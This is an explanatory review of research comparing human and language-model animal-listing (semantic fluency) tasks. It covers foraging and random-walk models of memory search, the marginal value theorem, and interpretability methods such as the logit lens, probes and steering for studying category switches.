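# Using mechanistic interpretability to study how large language models search their semantic memory

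## Semantic memory, list recall and the workings of a language model

Large language models are neural networks that produce text one small piece at a time. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside such networks, including which internal quantities carry which information and which of them affect the output. Researchers have recently applied it to a task from the psychology of memory, in which a person might have three minutes to name animals. People usually name runs of related animals (pets, then sea creatures, then farm animals) with jumps in between, and language models produce similar lists. Psychologists explain the human lists as the result of a search through memory. The lists alone cannot show whether anything comparable happens inside a model, because quite different processes can produce the same list. But researchers can measure every internal quantity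 in a model at every step, which they cannot do in a brain. In this work, "retrieval" means recalling what a model learned in training, not fetching documents from a database.

### Semantic memory and the fluency task

Semantic memory is general knowledge of concepts, words and facts, such as that whales are mammals or that hammers drive nails. Psychologists contrast it with episodic memory, memory of particular events in one's own life, such as a childhood visit to an aquarium. The psychologist Endel Tulving drew the contrast in a 1972 chapter, written after three conference papers on language understanding had used the new term "semantic memory". In 1987 he called the distinction "not at all original", since philosophers and researchers studying memory disorders had long held similar ideas.

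Researchers still use the term "semantic" in different ways. *What we mean when we say semantic* (Reilly, Shain and colleagues, 2024), a glossary by 52 scholars from several disciplines, points out that linguists usually use it to refer to the meaning of words, while memory researchers usually use it to refer to concepts, and that words do not map neatly onto concepts. This distinction matters for a language model because its input and output are text. A good list of animals shows that the model has a command of animal words, but any claim about concepts behind the words needs further evidence.

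The semantic fluency task asks a person to name as many members of a category as possible, typically within one to three minutes. Typical, familiar and early-learned words tend to come first, according to *Probabilistic modeling of the semantic fluency task with extended Markov networks* (2026). For a long time the usual score was the number of words. Troyer, Moscovitch and Winocur (1997), in *Clustering and switching as two components of verbal fluency*, looked instead at how people reach that number, and split performance into clustering, the production of words within a subcategory, and switching, the move from one subcategory to another. In this short list, a stroke marks each switch:

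> cat, hamster, dog, wolf / shark, dolphin, octopus / cow, sheep, pig

Ten animals make nine steps, and two of the nine are switches, so the switch rate is 2/9, or about 22 percent. The subcategories come from category norms, a published table that assigns each animal to one or more groups. A step counts as a switch only when the two neighbouring animals share no subcategory. Dog is both a pet and a canine, so the step from dog to wolf is not a switch, and a cluster that starts with pets can continue with canines.

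Troyer and colleagues tested 54 older and 41 younger adults and found that people who clustered more and people who switched more both named more words on semantic fluency. On phonemic fluency, where the words must share a sound or letter, switching was more closely related to the total than clustering was. When a second task divided the attention of 22 young adults, they switched less on the phonemic task but not on the semantic one. Troyer and colleagues concluded that clustering and switching can be separated, though this evidence separates them more clearly when people list words by letter than when they list animals.

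### Memory search as foraging

A bird feeding on berries stays at one bush until the berries grow scarce, then flies to another. Hills, Jones and Todd (2012), in *Optimal Foraging in Semantic Memory*, proposed that people search semantic memory in the same way, exploiting one patch of related items until it runs low and then exploring for a new one. To test this theory, called semantic foraging, they had 141 students type animal names for three minutes. The students produced 36.8 animals each on average and 369 different animals in total. The researchers extended Troyer's original table of 155 animals in 22 subcategories to cover all 369.

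Their model treats recall as a response to cues. The local cue is the animal just named, which favours similar animals. The global cue is the category "animals" as a whole, which favours common ones. In the sequence dog, cat, hamster, horse, the local cue carries the search as far as hamster. Then it drops out, and the global cue brings up horse, a frequent word that has little to do with hamsters. With both cues at work, the probability of recalling item $I$ is

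$$P(I) = \frac{S(Q_1,I)^{\beta_1}\,S(Q_2,I)^{\beta_2}}{\sum_{k} S(Q_1,I_k)^{\beta_1}\,S(Q_2,I_k)^{\beta_2}}$$

where $S(Q,I)$ is the strength with which cue $Q$ calls up item $I$, each $\beta$ is the weight of a cue, and the sum runs over all the items that could still come up. For the global cue, the strength came from the frequency of the word in Wikipedia. For the local cue, it came from the similarity of two words in BEAGLE, a program that builds a vector for each word out of the words that occur around it in a large body of text.

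A model that dropped the local cue at switches fit 85 of the 141 students (60%) better than one that used both cues throughout, but the median gain in fit was small. When the researchers marked switches by dips in similarity instead of by Troyer's table, the number rose to 131. Some of that improvement comes from the method itself, because a dip in similarity picks out exactly those steps that a similarity cue predicts badly.

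Two other findings bear more directly on the theory. The last animal before a switch tended to have fewer close neighbours still unnamed than the first animal after it, as expected if the old patch was depleted. People also slowed down at switches. In a second analysis of the same lists, Hills, Todd and Jones (2015), in *Foraging in Semantic Fields*, measured an average of 6.4 seconds for steps between subcategories and 3.8 seconds for steps within one. On the foraging account, the longer gap includes the time needed to give up on the old patch, find a new one and recall its first item. Brain-imaging studies also report distinctive activity at switches. However, none of this proves that people decide to leave a patch, because Abbott, Austerweil and Griffiths (2015), in *Random walks on semantic networks can resemble optimal foraging*, obtained similar patterns from a random walk over a network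 of word associations.

### When to leave a patch

Foraging theory also has an answer to the question of when a searcher ought to move on. The ecologist Eric Charnov published it in 1976 as the marginal value theorem: leave a patch when its current yield falls to the average yield of the whole environment, travel included. Let $g(t)$ be the total gain after time $t$ in a patch and $t_B$ the average time needed to travel between patches. The overall rate of gain is

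$$R(t) = \frac{g(t)}{t + t_B}$$

At the maximum the derivative of $R$ is zero, which gives $g'(t^*)\,(t^* + t_B) = g(t^*)$. Dividing both sides by $t^* + t_B$ yields the rule:

$$g'(t^*) = \frac{g(t^*)}{t^* + t_B} = R^*$$

The left side is the patch's yield at the moment the forager leaves, and the right side is the best average the forager can achieve.

This invented example applies the rule to a person listing animals, with the same timing in every cluster. The person recalls the first animal at the end of the switch and the next four 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds after the first, because each is harder to find than the last. The table gives the overall rate, in animals per second, for a person who always leaves a cluster after a given number of animals.

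| Leave after | Time in cluster | Rate if a switch takes 6 s | Rate if a switch takes 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 animal | 0 s | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 2 animals | 2 s | 0.250 | 0.143 |
| 3 animals | 5 s | 0.273 | 0.176 |
| 4 animals | 10 s | 0.250 | 0.182 |
| 5 animals | 20 s | 0.192 | 0.156 |

It is worth staying longer before switching when switches take longer. If a switch takes six seconds, it is best to leave after the third animal, because the fourth would take another five seconds, a rate of 0.2 animals per second, and the person can average 0.273 by moving on. If a switch takes twelve seconds, the best average drops to 0.182, and the fourth animal becomes worth waiting for.

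*Foraging Theory Up, Down, and Sideways* (Stephens, 1988) lists the theorem's conditions, including a gain curve that eventually bends downward and a forager that already has full information about the environment. The theorem does not specify a mechanism. A person could satisfy it by picturing a walk through a zoo or by any other method, as long as the timing is right.

To test whether people leave a cluster at the right time, Hills and colleagues (2012) compared the gap before the last animal in a cluster with each student's overall average gap. The two did not differ significantly for 132 of the 141 students, and the last gap was shorter for the other nine, so there was no sign of people staying too long. But each student switched only about 17 times, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that none exists. Students whose last gaps were further from their average also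 named fewer animals, which suggests that good timing helps. Part of that relation may be arithmetic, though, because the researchers measured the distance in seconds. Slow students have longer gaps of every kind, which tends to make that distance larger, and they also name fewer animals.

Zemla, Gooding and Austerweil (2023) ran a sharper test in *Evidence for optimal semantic search throughout adulthood*, calculating the best leaving time from the data much as the table does. They analysed 1,581 lists from 527 adults. A switch took 5.9 seconds on average. Given that and the average pace of recall within a cluster, the best time to leave was 6.89 seconds after the cluster's first animal, and the adults left after 6.99 seconds on average. Many of the 27,736 clusters could still have ended too early or too late, even with an average so close to the optimum. In *Switching, fast and slow*, Ovando-Tellez,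 Vigreux and colleagues (2025) found departures of this sort in a related task, in which French speakers gave associations to words with several meanings. The theorem held broadly, but some switches came faster than a person's average response and some steps within a cluster came slower.

### How a language model produces the next animal

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that works on tokens. A token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. "Cat" is normally a single token, while a rarer name such as "pangolin" may take two or three. The model first replaces each token of the text with a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Every layer of the network reads from the residual stream and adds something to it:

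$$h_L = h_{L-1} + a_L + m_L$$

Here $h_L$ is the residual stream at one position after layer $L$, $a_L$ is the contribution of attention, and $m_L$ is the contribution of the multilayer perceptron (MLP).

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head compares the current position with all earlier ones, gives them weights that add up to one, and copies over a mixture of their information in those proportions. The position at the end of a list can therefore receive information about "shark", ten words back. The MLP works on one position at a time. It passes the vector through a large set of simple units, each of which responds to some pattern in the vector, and adds their combined output to the stream. Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google with about nine billion parameters, performs both steps in each of its 42 layers.

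After the last layer the model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, a fixed table with one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The result is a score $z_i$ for each token $i$, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the sampling temperature, which the user sets. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, "cat" with a score of 2 and "shark" with a score of 0. The probability of "cat" is 98 percent at $T = 0.5$, 88 percent at $T = 1$ and 73 percent at $T = 2$. Raising the temperature therefore shifts probability from high-scoring tokens to low-scoring ones. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next.

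The recall rule in the foraging model has the same mathematical form. The logarithm of each cue's strength is multiplied by the cue's weight, and the sum of these products corresponds to the score $z$ at a temperature of 1. The shared formula makes the two kinds of probability easy to compare, but it is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

In a list with commas, the model computes its probabilities for the next animal at the comma, so a switch from "wolf" to "shark" can be studied in the residual stream at the comma after "wolf". Whether a switch occurs also depends on chance. If the model gives 70 percent probability to further sea animals at some comma and 30 percent to everything else, about three lists in ten will switch there. The internal state at that comma is identical in all ten, so no measurement taken there could predict which lists will switch. Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026),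 in *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, had five open models write animal lists at a temperature of 0.9, drawing only from the most probable tokens that together held 95 percent of the probability, so some of the switches in those lists are due to chance.

### Retrieval without a store or a clock

A transformer uses the same weights, the numbers fixed by training, both to store whatever it has learned about animals and to compute its output, whereas a database keeps its records separate from the program that searches them. Recall in a transformer can therefore only mean that the weights, applied to the text so far, make an animal's name probable enough at some position for the random draw to select it.

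Listing "shark" doesn't change a model's weights, and the word is just as available in a fresh conversation. So if a patch becomes depleted as the model writes its list, the cause must be the text. Attention heads at later positions can read "shark" in the list, and later layers can lower the score of a repeat. In the fluency experiments, each entry vanished from the screen once it was typed, so people had to remember what they had already named, whereas a model's attention heads can read its whole list.

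The model also has no pauses to measure. Each token takes one pass through the same number of layers, whether or not the next animal is closely related to the last. Long names need more passes, but only because they contain more tokens. The nearest substitute for hesitation is uncertainty, measured by how low a probability the model gave to the next animal. Leckie and colleagues compare the longer human pause at a switch with the model's lower probability there. The comparison is reasonable, but it is between a duration and a degree of confidence, which have no necessary connection in a transformer.

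The lack of a time measure is most serious for the marginal value theorem, which is about gain per unit of time. If time is counted in animals named, a switch between patches takes one step, like any other move. A list without repeats or errors then yields exactly one animal per step wherever the switches fall, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one leaving point to another. A study that describes a model as foraging therefore needs its own measure of what a patch still has to offer, and the quality of the description depends on that measure. Lacosse, Duarte and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Emerging Human-like Strategies for Semantic Memory Foraging in Large Language Models* that the models run on "an entirely different cognitive architecture" and may reproduce the patterns of human language without the mechanisms that produce them in people.

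### Behaviour, readout, decoding and intervention

Research on this question draws on four kinds of evidence, and they support claims of different strength.

Behavioural evidence comes from the finished lists: how long the clusters are, how often the model switches between them, and which subcategory tends to follow which. This evidence can show that a model's output has the pattern expected from a certain kind of search, but not that such a search produced it.

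A readout translates an internal state into scores for words. The simplest readout is the set of probabilities at the last layer. The logit lens gives scores for an earlier layer by applying the unembedding matrix to the residual stream there, skipping the remaining layers. Lacosse and colleagues used it on a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta's open Llama series to compare, at each layer, the probability of staying in a subcategory with that of leaving it. A readout can show which words a state favours at a given layer and position, provided the translation is accurate for that layer.

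Decoding doesn't require an existing translation of the network's activations, the internal values it computes as it runs. A researcher records activations at many steps, labels each step as a switch or not, and trains a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the label from the activations. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random switch above a random non-switch; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Success on new data shows that the activations contain information related to switching, but not that the model uses it. The information may also be about something that merely correlates with switching, such as the length of the list so far. Hills and colleagues found that switches in the human lists became more frequent as recall went on. If a model's lists do the same, a probe that detected only list length would still beat guessing.

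In an intervention, the experimenter changes an activation while the model runs and compares the output with that of an unaltered run. Steering, the most common form in this research, adds a chosen direction to the residual stream. Because any large enough change may disrupt a list, the experimenter also needs to test an unrelated direction of equal size, as Leckie and colleagues did when they steered models towards more or less switching. If the two directions affect switching differently, this shows that adding the chosen direction can change switching. It is harder to show that the model relies on that direction when there is no intervention, since an artificial change can act through routes that ordinary processing seldom uses.

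## Collecting lists, marking switches and comparing them with human lists

Researchers first use the finished lists to find where the model switches between categories. How often it seems to switch depends partly on the prompt, the length of the list, the treatment of invalid answers and the table of categories, so researchers need to settle these before they look at any activations.

### Prompts, sampling and list length

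People in fluency experiments usually have a time limit. The adults in Zemla and colleagues (2023) had three minutes per list and named 33.7 animals on average. A time limit isn't meaningful for a model, so the researcher has to decide how the list starts, how long it runs and how much randomness to allow.

Leckie and colleagues gave each model a simple instruction, "Name as many different animals as you can, one after another", and asked for only a comma-separated list. They collected 100 lists per model, each with a different random seed, and cut lists off at 200 tokens. The average length ranged from 36.0 animals for Gemma-2-9B to 64.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. An animal and its comma take about three tokens, so 200 tokens hold about 65 animals. The limit therefore probably cut off many of the Llama lists, while Gemma probably stopped by itself most of the time.

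If models, like people, switch more often as a list goes on, longer lists will have higher switch rates simply because they are longer. Lacosse and colleagues cut their lists to 35 animals to avoid this. In *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández (2026) instead picked a target length for each model list at random from the lengths of the human lists.

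The two groups also differed in how they varied the model's lists. Lacosse and colleagues started each list with the first animal from a human list and asked the model to continue with animals "that come to mind", without repeating itself. This varies the starting points, but it also gives the model the person's first category. Paris-Colombo and colleagues used role-play, asking the model to describe the characteristics of one of 30 occupations and then answer as a person who had them. The role can also influence the list, since a model playing a fisherman may well name fish first, whereas the people in the comparison had played no roles.

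Temperature directly affects switching. At zero, the program always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt always produces the same list. Higher temperatures make the lists vary and increase the chance of selecting unlikely animals, including many that would start a new cluster. The cut-off in Leckie and colleagues' sampling has the opposite effect, because it discards improbable continuations, some of which would have been switches.

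### Invalid and repeated animals

Invalid answers and repeats are both hard to define. Zemla, Cao and colleagues (2020) present *SNAFU*, a free program that scores fluency lists, and point out that researchers have no common standard for answers such as unicorn, amoeba or mare. Cougar, puma and mountain lion are names for the same species, so a list with all three can be scored as three animals or as one animal and two repeats. The program accepts any animal in its table, which has almost 900 entries in its largest version. It counts only exact repeats unless the researcher tells it to merge certain names.

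Repeats can badly distort a switch rate. A model that loops through cow, pig, goat, cow, pig, goat never switches, and a scorer who keeps the repeats will record what looks like a long and thorough search through farm animals. SNAFU keeps repeats and invalid items when it counts switches, unless the researcher removes them first.

Leckie and colleagues skipped animals missing from their table. These made up 2.4 percent of all items, ranging from none for Gemma-2-9B to 5.5 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. Lacosse and colleagues were stricter and discarded any list with even one invalid item. They started with 699 human lists and 699 from each of four Llama models, which had 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They discarded 3 percent of the human lists, keeping 681, and 18 percent of the model lists, keeping 2,285 of 2,796. They discarded 28 percent of the lists from the 3-billion-parameter model.

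A few missing animals are enough to cause such losses. If each animal has the same small probability $q$ of being missing from the table, a list of 35 is kept with probability $(1-q)^{35}$. A loss of 18 percent corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.006, or one animal in 170. The table also favours human lists, because SNAFU's tables build on the one that Hills and colleagues had fitted to their own students' answers. A model's entire list can be lost if it includes an animal that no student named. If unusual animals tend to come at switches, the filter will have lowered the models' switch rate more than the human one.

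### Marking the switches

The example below uses an invented table of categories. Most of the ten animals have one label, but alligator is both a reptile and a water animal (as in Leckie and colleagues' extended version of Troyer's table), dog is a pet and a canine, and chicken is a farm animal and a bird. The last column shows what happens if these three keep only their first label.

| Step | Shared category | Switch? | Switch with one label each? |
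|---|---|---|---|
| zebra → lion | African animals | no | no |
| lion → snake | none | yes | yes |
| snake → alligator | reptiles | no | no |
| alligator → shark | water animals | no | yes |
| shark → hamster | none | yes | yes |
| hamster → dog | pets | no | no |
| dog → wolf | canines | no | yes |
| wolf → chicken | none | yes | yes |
| chicken → eagle | birds | no | yes |

The switch rate is 3/9, or 33 percent, with the full table and 6/9, or 67 percent, with one label per animal. An extra label can turn a switch into a non-switch but never the reverse, so a table with more overlap always gives an equal or lower rate. Studies use different tables. Zemla and colleagues (2023) used one with 30 categories, merged from several earlier tables, while other researchers have reduced the 22 categories of Hills and colleagues to 16.

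SNAFU also offers a stricter rule, which ends a cluster when the next animal doesn't share a category common to every animal in the cluster. Under this rule, shark starts a new cluster because snake is not a water animal, and wolf starts another because hamster is not a canine. The same list now has five switches in nine steps. Lacosse and colleagues and Leckie and colleagues both used the looser rule, which compares only neighbours.

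A switch rate is easier to interpret next to the rate expected for the same animals in random order. The ten animals above form 45 pairs, six of which share a category, so each step in a random order would be a switch with probability 39/45, or 87 percent. The actual order is far more clustered than that. The switch rate alone can mislead because it also depends on which animals are named. A list of only farm animals, for example, has no switches in any order. A model that names fewer kinds of animals than people do will tend to have a lower switch rate, even if it orders them no differently.

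### Groupings from attention patterns

A fixed table sorts everyone's answers into the same groups. Someone who names cat and then mouse may be thinking of predators and prey, and someone who names elephant and then whale may be thinking of large animals. If the table lacks those groups, both pairs count as switches.

*Context-Aware Automatic Coding of Category Fluency Using LLMs* describes an alternative that makes separate groups for each list. The method feeds a finished human list into a language model, which generates nothing, and derives the groups from the model's attention weights. The researchers tested this on the lists from Hills and colleagues, using the students' response times. If the groups are real, people should slow down at the boundaries between them, and the attention weights were computed without the response times. With groups from the middle layers, the slowdown at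 boundaries was up to 30 percent greater than with the fixed table.

This is good evidence that attention patterns carry information about how people group animals. The 30 percent gain is a maximum, though, and could be smaller on lists that were not used to choose the layer. Applying the method to a model's own lists is harder to justify, because a model has no response times to check the groups against, and a researcher who marks switches by attention cannot then use the same attention weights to explain them. *Components of Creativity* (2025) instead uses attention to predict switches, and reports that attention-based measures separate switching from clustering better than token probabilities do.

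### How model lists compare with human lists

Lacosse and colleagues summarised their lists in transition matrices, which give the probability that an animal from one category is followed by another from the same category or by one from each of the other categories. The average human matrix and the average model matrix had a rank correlation of 0.70. People and models were both more likely to stay in a category than to move to any particular other one. But people switched categories at 55 percent of steps and the models at only 40 percent, so Lacosse and colleagues concluded that the models exploit each cluster more thoroughly.

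The correlation of 0.70 is high, but some of it would appear in any two sets of lists with the same popular animals. If people and models both name many farm animals, the probability of moving into that category will be high in both matrices, whatever order the animals are listed in. Shuffling each list and recomputing the correlation would show how much of it depends on order. The difference in switch rates could also reflect a narrower choice of animals, in addition to a greater tendency to stay within a category.

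The average of 40 percent may also hide differences between models. Leckie and colleagues report list lengths and cluster sizes for their models, and one can estimate switch rates from these. A list of $n$ animals in clusters of average size $c$ has about $n/c - 1$ switches in $n - 1$ steps.

| Model | Animals per list | Animals per cluster | Estimated switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 36.0 | 3.2 | 0.29 |
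| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.8 | 2.9 | 0.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1 | 2.7 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.3 | 2.4 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.1 | 2.2 | 0.44 |

The estimate for Gemma-2-9B agrees with the rate of 0.29 that Leckie and colleagues measured. All five models had the same prompt and table of categories, but their rates differ by as much as people and models do in the other study.

An older model even switched more often than people. Heineman, Koenen and Varma (2024), in *Towards a path dependent account of category fluency*, had the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat produce animal lists and found switches at 65 percent of steps. With the same 16-category table, the students in the study by Hills and colleagues switched at 45 percent of steps. Lacosse and colleagues, who used a different table and more lists, found a rate ten percentage points higher for people than Hills and colleagues did. Switch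 rates can therefore be compared within a study but hardly at all between studies.

Paris-Colombo and colleagues avoided category tables altogether. They compared 82 people with three commercial models from 2024 and 2025, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at eight temperatures from 0 to 1. A separate program turned words into vectors, and the researchers computed three measures from these:

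- Distance to next is the average size of a step. The program first converts "cat" into a vector, then "cat dog", then "cat dog shark", and the measure is the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) between successive vectors.
- Entropy is meant to capture how unpredictable the step sizes are. Each step counts as large or small relative to the median step in the same list, and the measure is the entropy of the resulting sequence, adjusted for its length.
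- Distance to centroid is the overall spread of a list, the average cosine distance between each animal's own vector and the mean of them all.

Across all temperatures, people scored higher than each of the three models on every measure. This agrees with the lower switch rate in Lacosse and colleagues' lists. Paris-Colombo and colleagues had predicted larger steps and more entropy for the models, because earlier studies of word networks had found the models' associations more dispersed. The entropy result is the hardest to interpret, because splitting the steps at each list's own median makes about half of them large and half small, so the simple entropy of those two proportions is always close to its maximum. Differences in entropy between lists must come from the adjustment for length or from some further use of the order of steps.

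The next table shows the temperatures at which each model came close to people. For the two distances, it lists the settings at which the difference between the model and people was not statistically significant.

| Model | Entropy, closest settings | Distance to next | Distance to centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0, 0.15, 0.60, 0.75, 1.0 | about 0.30 to 0.90 |
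| GPT-4o | 0 | 0, 0.45, 0.60, 1.0 | none |

Paris-Colombo and colleagues report that no setting matched people on all three measures. Claude, for example, needed a temperature of 0.75 or 0.90 to take steps of human size, but 0.60 to reach the human spread. The way temperature works makes such conflicts likely. The ratio of the probabilities of two candidate tokens is

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = e^{(z_i - z_j)/T}$$

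so temperature changes how strongly the model favours one candidate over another but never which of them it favours. A single number has to serve for the short steps within a cluster, the jumps between clusters and the range of the whole list. If a model ranks its candidates differently from people, no temperature will correct that.

However, some of the apparent matches are probably due to chance. GPT-4o's step size was close to the human one at temperatures of 0.45 and 0.60 but not at 0.30 or 0.75, and an effect of temperature should not appear and disappear in this way. Each model produced only 30 lists at each setting, one per occupation, which is too few for a non-significant difference to show that the model matches humans. Paris-Colombo and colleagues suggest that training models to be good assistants may have narrowed their lists, but the study cannot test this because all three models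 had undergone such training.

Models would need to match how much people vary, as well as the human averages. Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, compared people and models on a version of the task where words must start with a given letter. Some models, especially Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came close to the human averages, but none varied as much as people do. Newer models and modes with extra reasoning often varied less. Pooling lists from different models didn't help much, probably because their vocabularies overlap heavily. Sampling a hundred lists from one model means using the same weights each time, unlike testing a hundred people who have each learned about animals in their own way.

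### Foraging or a random walk

Even a perfect match between model lists and human lists would not show how the model searches its memory, because psychologists still disagree about how people search theirs. In the foraging model of Hills and colleagues, people switch by changing from a local cue to a global one. Abbott, Austerweil and Griffiths (2015) showed that a random walk can produce the same pattern without a change of cue. Their network links words that people associate with each other, such as dog and cat. The walk starts at the word "animal" and moves to a random linked word at each step. The first visit to an animal counts as naming it, and the number of steps between consecutive first visits represents the response time.

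Suppose the walk goes animal, dog, cat, dog, cat, lion. Only the first visit to each animal counts, so the list is dog, cat, lion. Cat comes one step after dog, but lion comes three steps after cat because the walk first returns to dog and cat. Pets mostly link to other pets, so the walk tends to stay among them and add several to the list in a row. By the time it leaves, it has usually repeated some of them. The walk therefore produces a cluster followed by a pause and a switch, although nothing in it monitors the cluster or decides to leave.

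Hills and his co-authors replied that the network itself had produced the result. Its links come from people who said what a word brought to mind, which is a memory search much like the fluency task, so the network may already contain the results of the process it is supposed to explain. *Simple Search Algorithms on Semantic Networks Learned from Language Use* (Nematzadeh, Miscevic and Stevenson, 2016) tested this objection by building networks without association data. One came from a program that learned word meanings from speech addressed to children. The researchers tried 36 combinations of walk length and link threshold, chosen from the ranges that had worked best in preliminary runs. A walk that picked its links with equal probability matched people in both the number of animals and the timing in 64 percent of the combinations. When the researchers required the pause at a switch to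 be as long as the human one, only 11 percent passed.

The same kind of walk also matched people, though less often, on a network built from the BEAGLE vectors that Hills and colleagues had used. There, 11 percent of combinations matched, or 19 percent if the walk favoured stronger links, and none passed the stricter test. So a random walk can produce the human pattern without association data. But the main network of Nematzadeh and colleagues took each word's features from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary that already lists crocodile under reptile, so it did not learn its categories from speech alone.

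Heineman and colleagues then looked at why the evidence had failed to separate the theories. The usual test takes a human list and checks whether a model's predictions change sharply where the person switched. The foraging model and the random walk both pass. Llama 2 also passes when given human lists, since its uncertainty about the next animal rises at the switches. This is not very surprising, because a switch is by definition a step between animals from different groups, and such steps are unusual in any model that places related animals close together.

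Their alternative was to have each model generate lists of its own. They produced 1,000 lists per model and compared them with the 141 human lists by means of BLEU, a score from research on machine translation:

$$\text{BLEU} = (p_1\,p_2\,p_3)^{1/3} \times \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1 - L_h/L_g}\right)$$

Here $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ measure the overlap with human lists in single animals, adjacent pairs and runs of three. The second factor penalises a generated list whose length $L_g$ is shorter than the human length $L_h$. The last row of the table gives the values for the human lists.

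| Source of the lists | BLEU for animals | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk on word associations | 0.079 | 44.8% |
| Local and global cue, word frequencies from Wikipedia | 0.062 | 32.8% |
| Local and global cue, frequencies from the human lists | 0.122 | 49.8% |
| The same plus a cue for the next subcategory | 0.182 | 21.4% |
| Llama 2 alone | 0.036 | 65.3% |
| Llama 2 plus the global cue | 0.214 | 39.3% |
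| People | 0.220 | 44.6% |

The random walk reproduced the human switch rate almost exactly, but its lists had little else in common with human lists. The model with a subcategory cue came much closer to the human sequences but switched less than half as often as people. A study that compared only switch rates would have picked the random walk, which is the worse model judged by what people list.

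Heineman and colleagues read these results as support for foraging because adding a global cue improved the lists so much, including those of Llama 2. But the successful versions of that cue used frequencies from the same 141 human lists that the researchers then used for scoring. The cue therefore gave the model information about which animals these students tended to name, and the random walk had no such information. With frequencies from Wikipedia, an independent source, the foraging model scored slightly below the random walk. A fairer test would estimate the frequencies from half of the students' lists, score the generated lists against the other half, and give the random walk the same information.

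A second experiment varied the randomness while keeping the foraging model and its network fixed. Always taking the most probable animal gave a BLEU of 0.21, sampling at a temperature of 0.9 gave 0.06 and a random walk gave 0.08. Heineman and colleagues concluded that switching comes from a deliberate mechanism rather than from noise. But BLEU rewards typical lists. A single list of the most common animals in their most common order will overlap with many human lists, even though the lists from a real group of people vary.

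The two theories differ on what happens just before a switch. In the foraging theory, the searcher has to track what is left in the current patch and change its cue when little remains. In the random-walk theory, the searcher tracks nothing, and a step out of a cluster is the same kind of step as any other. A language model fits neither description exactly, since the next animal it names depends on the whole list so far, but researchers can look inside the model for a quantity that tracks how much of the current patch is left.

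## Reading switches from token probabilities

The output probabilities at each comma are the easiest internal quantity to read, and they cover every animal the model could have named next. A researcher can use them to estimate how likely a switch was at that point, as well as check whether one occurred.

### Two sets of words at each comma

Before each animal in a list, Lacosse and colleagues split the vocabulary into two sets and averaged the token probabilities in each. Suppose the list begins "dog, cat," and the category norms class both animals as pets. The within-category set then contains hamster, rabbit and the other pets, which would continue the cluster. The between-category set contains animals that share no category with cat, and naming one would end the cluster.

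The probability of a switch depends on the total probability of each set of animals, not the average. If 20 pets have an average probability of 0.02 and 300 other animals have an average of 0.002, a pet is on average ten times as likely as another animal. But the pets total 0.4 and the other animals total 0.6, so the next animal will probably not be a pet. Averages are still useful for comparing one comma in the list with another if the sets stay about the same size.

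Many animal names take more than one token, so in practice the first token has to stand for the whole name. The first token is the right one to use because it seems to need the most computation. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) found that when the answer to a factual question took several tokens, the first reached the top ranks in later layers than the rest did. However, some first tokens are ambiguous, such as "Guinea", which could begin guinea pig or guinea fowl, animals that belong to different categories.

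Animals already on the list are a bigger problem. A model usually gives repeats a low probability, so if these animals stay in the within-category set, the set's average probability will fall as the cluster grows, even if the remaining members are as probable as before. Removing each animal from the set once it appears on the list avoids this.

### Output probabilities at human switches

Lacosse and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B read the human lists and compared its output probabilities at each switch with those one animal earlier. At the switch, the average probability for the within-category set was 0.158 standard deviations lower, the average for the between-category set was 0.144 higher, and the probability of the animal the person named was 0.184 lower. All three differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001) but small. If the values follow bell curves of equal width, a difference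 of 0.158 means that a random switch has a lower within-category average than a random preceding step about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. The comparison may understate the effect, because people switched at more than half of all steps, so the animal before a switch was often a switch itself.

The researchers also tried to detect switches from the surprisal of each animal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. This worked much better, with an AUC of 0.751, and larger models did better than smaller ones. That AUC corresponds to a difference of almost one standard deviation, on the same bell-curve assumption.

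However, an animal's surprisal can be computed only once the animal is known, so the AUC of 0.751 measures how well the model's probabilities identify a switch after the fact. The averages for the two sets are the better measure of anticipation because they are available at the comma, before the person's choice, but they changed only slightly.

### The logit lens

The output probabilities come from the last layer. To see where in the network a preference for staying or leaving appears, Lacosse and colleagues repeated the analysis at earlier layers with the logit lens. A researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced this method in 2020 in a blog post, *interpreting GPT*. The final residual stream is the state after layer $L$ plus everything that later layers add to it:

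$$h_{\text{final}} = h_L + \sum_{k>L}(a_k + m_k)$$

The logit lens sets the whole sum to zero and treats $h_L$ as if it were the final state:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_L) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_L)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, Norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before it, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The method needs no training and gives a probability for every token at every layer.

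The lens often works because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, which makes the model more likely to represent the same thing in the same way at every layer. But as the original post points out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly the same output, and the lens would show nonsense. In the GPT-2 model examined there, the lens sometimes gave unrelated words such as "Garland" at the earliest layers.

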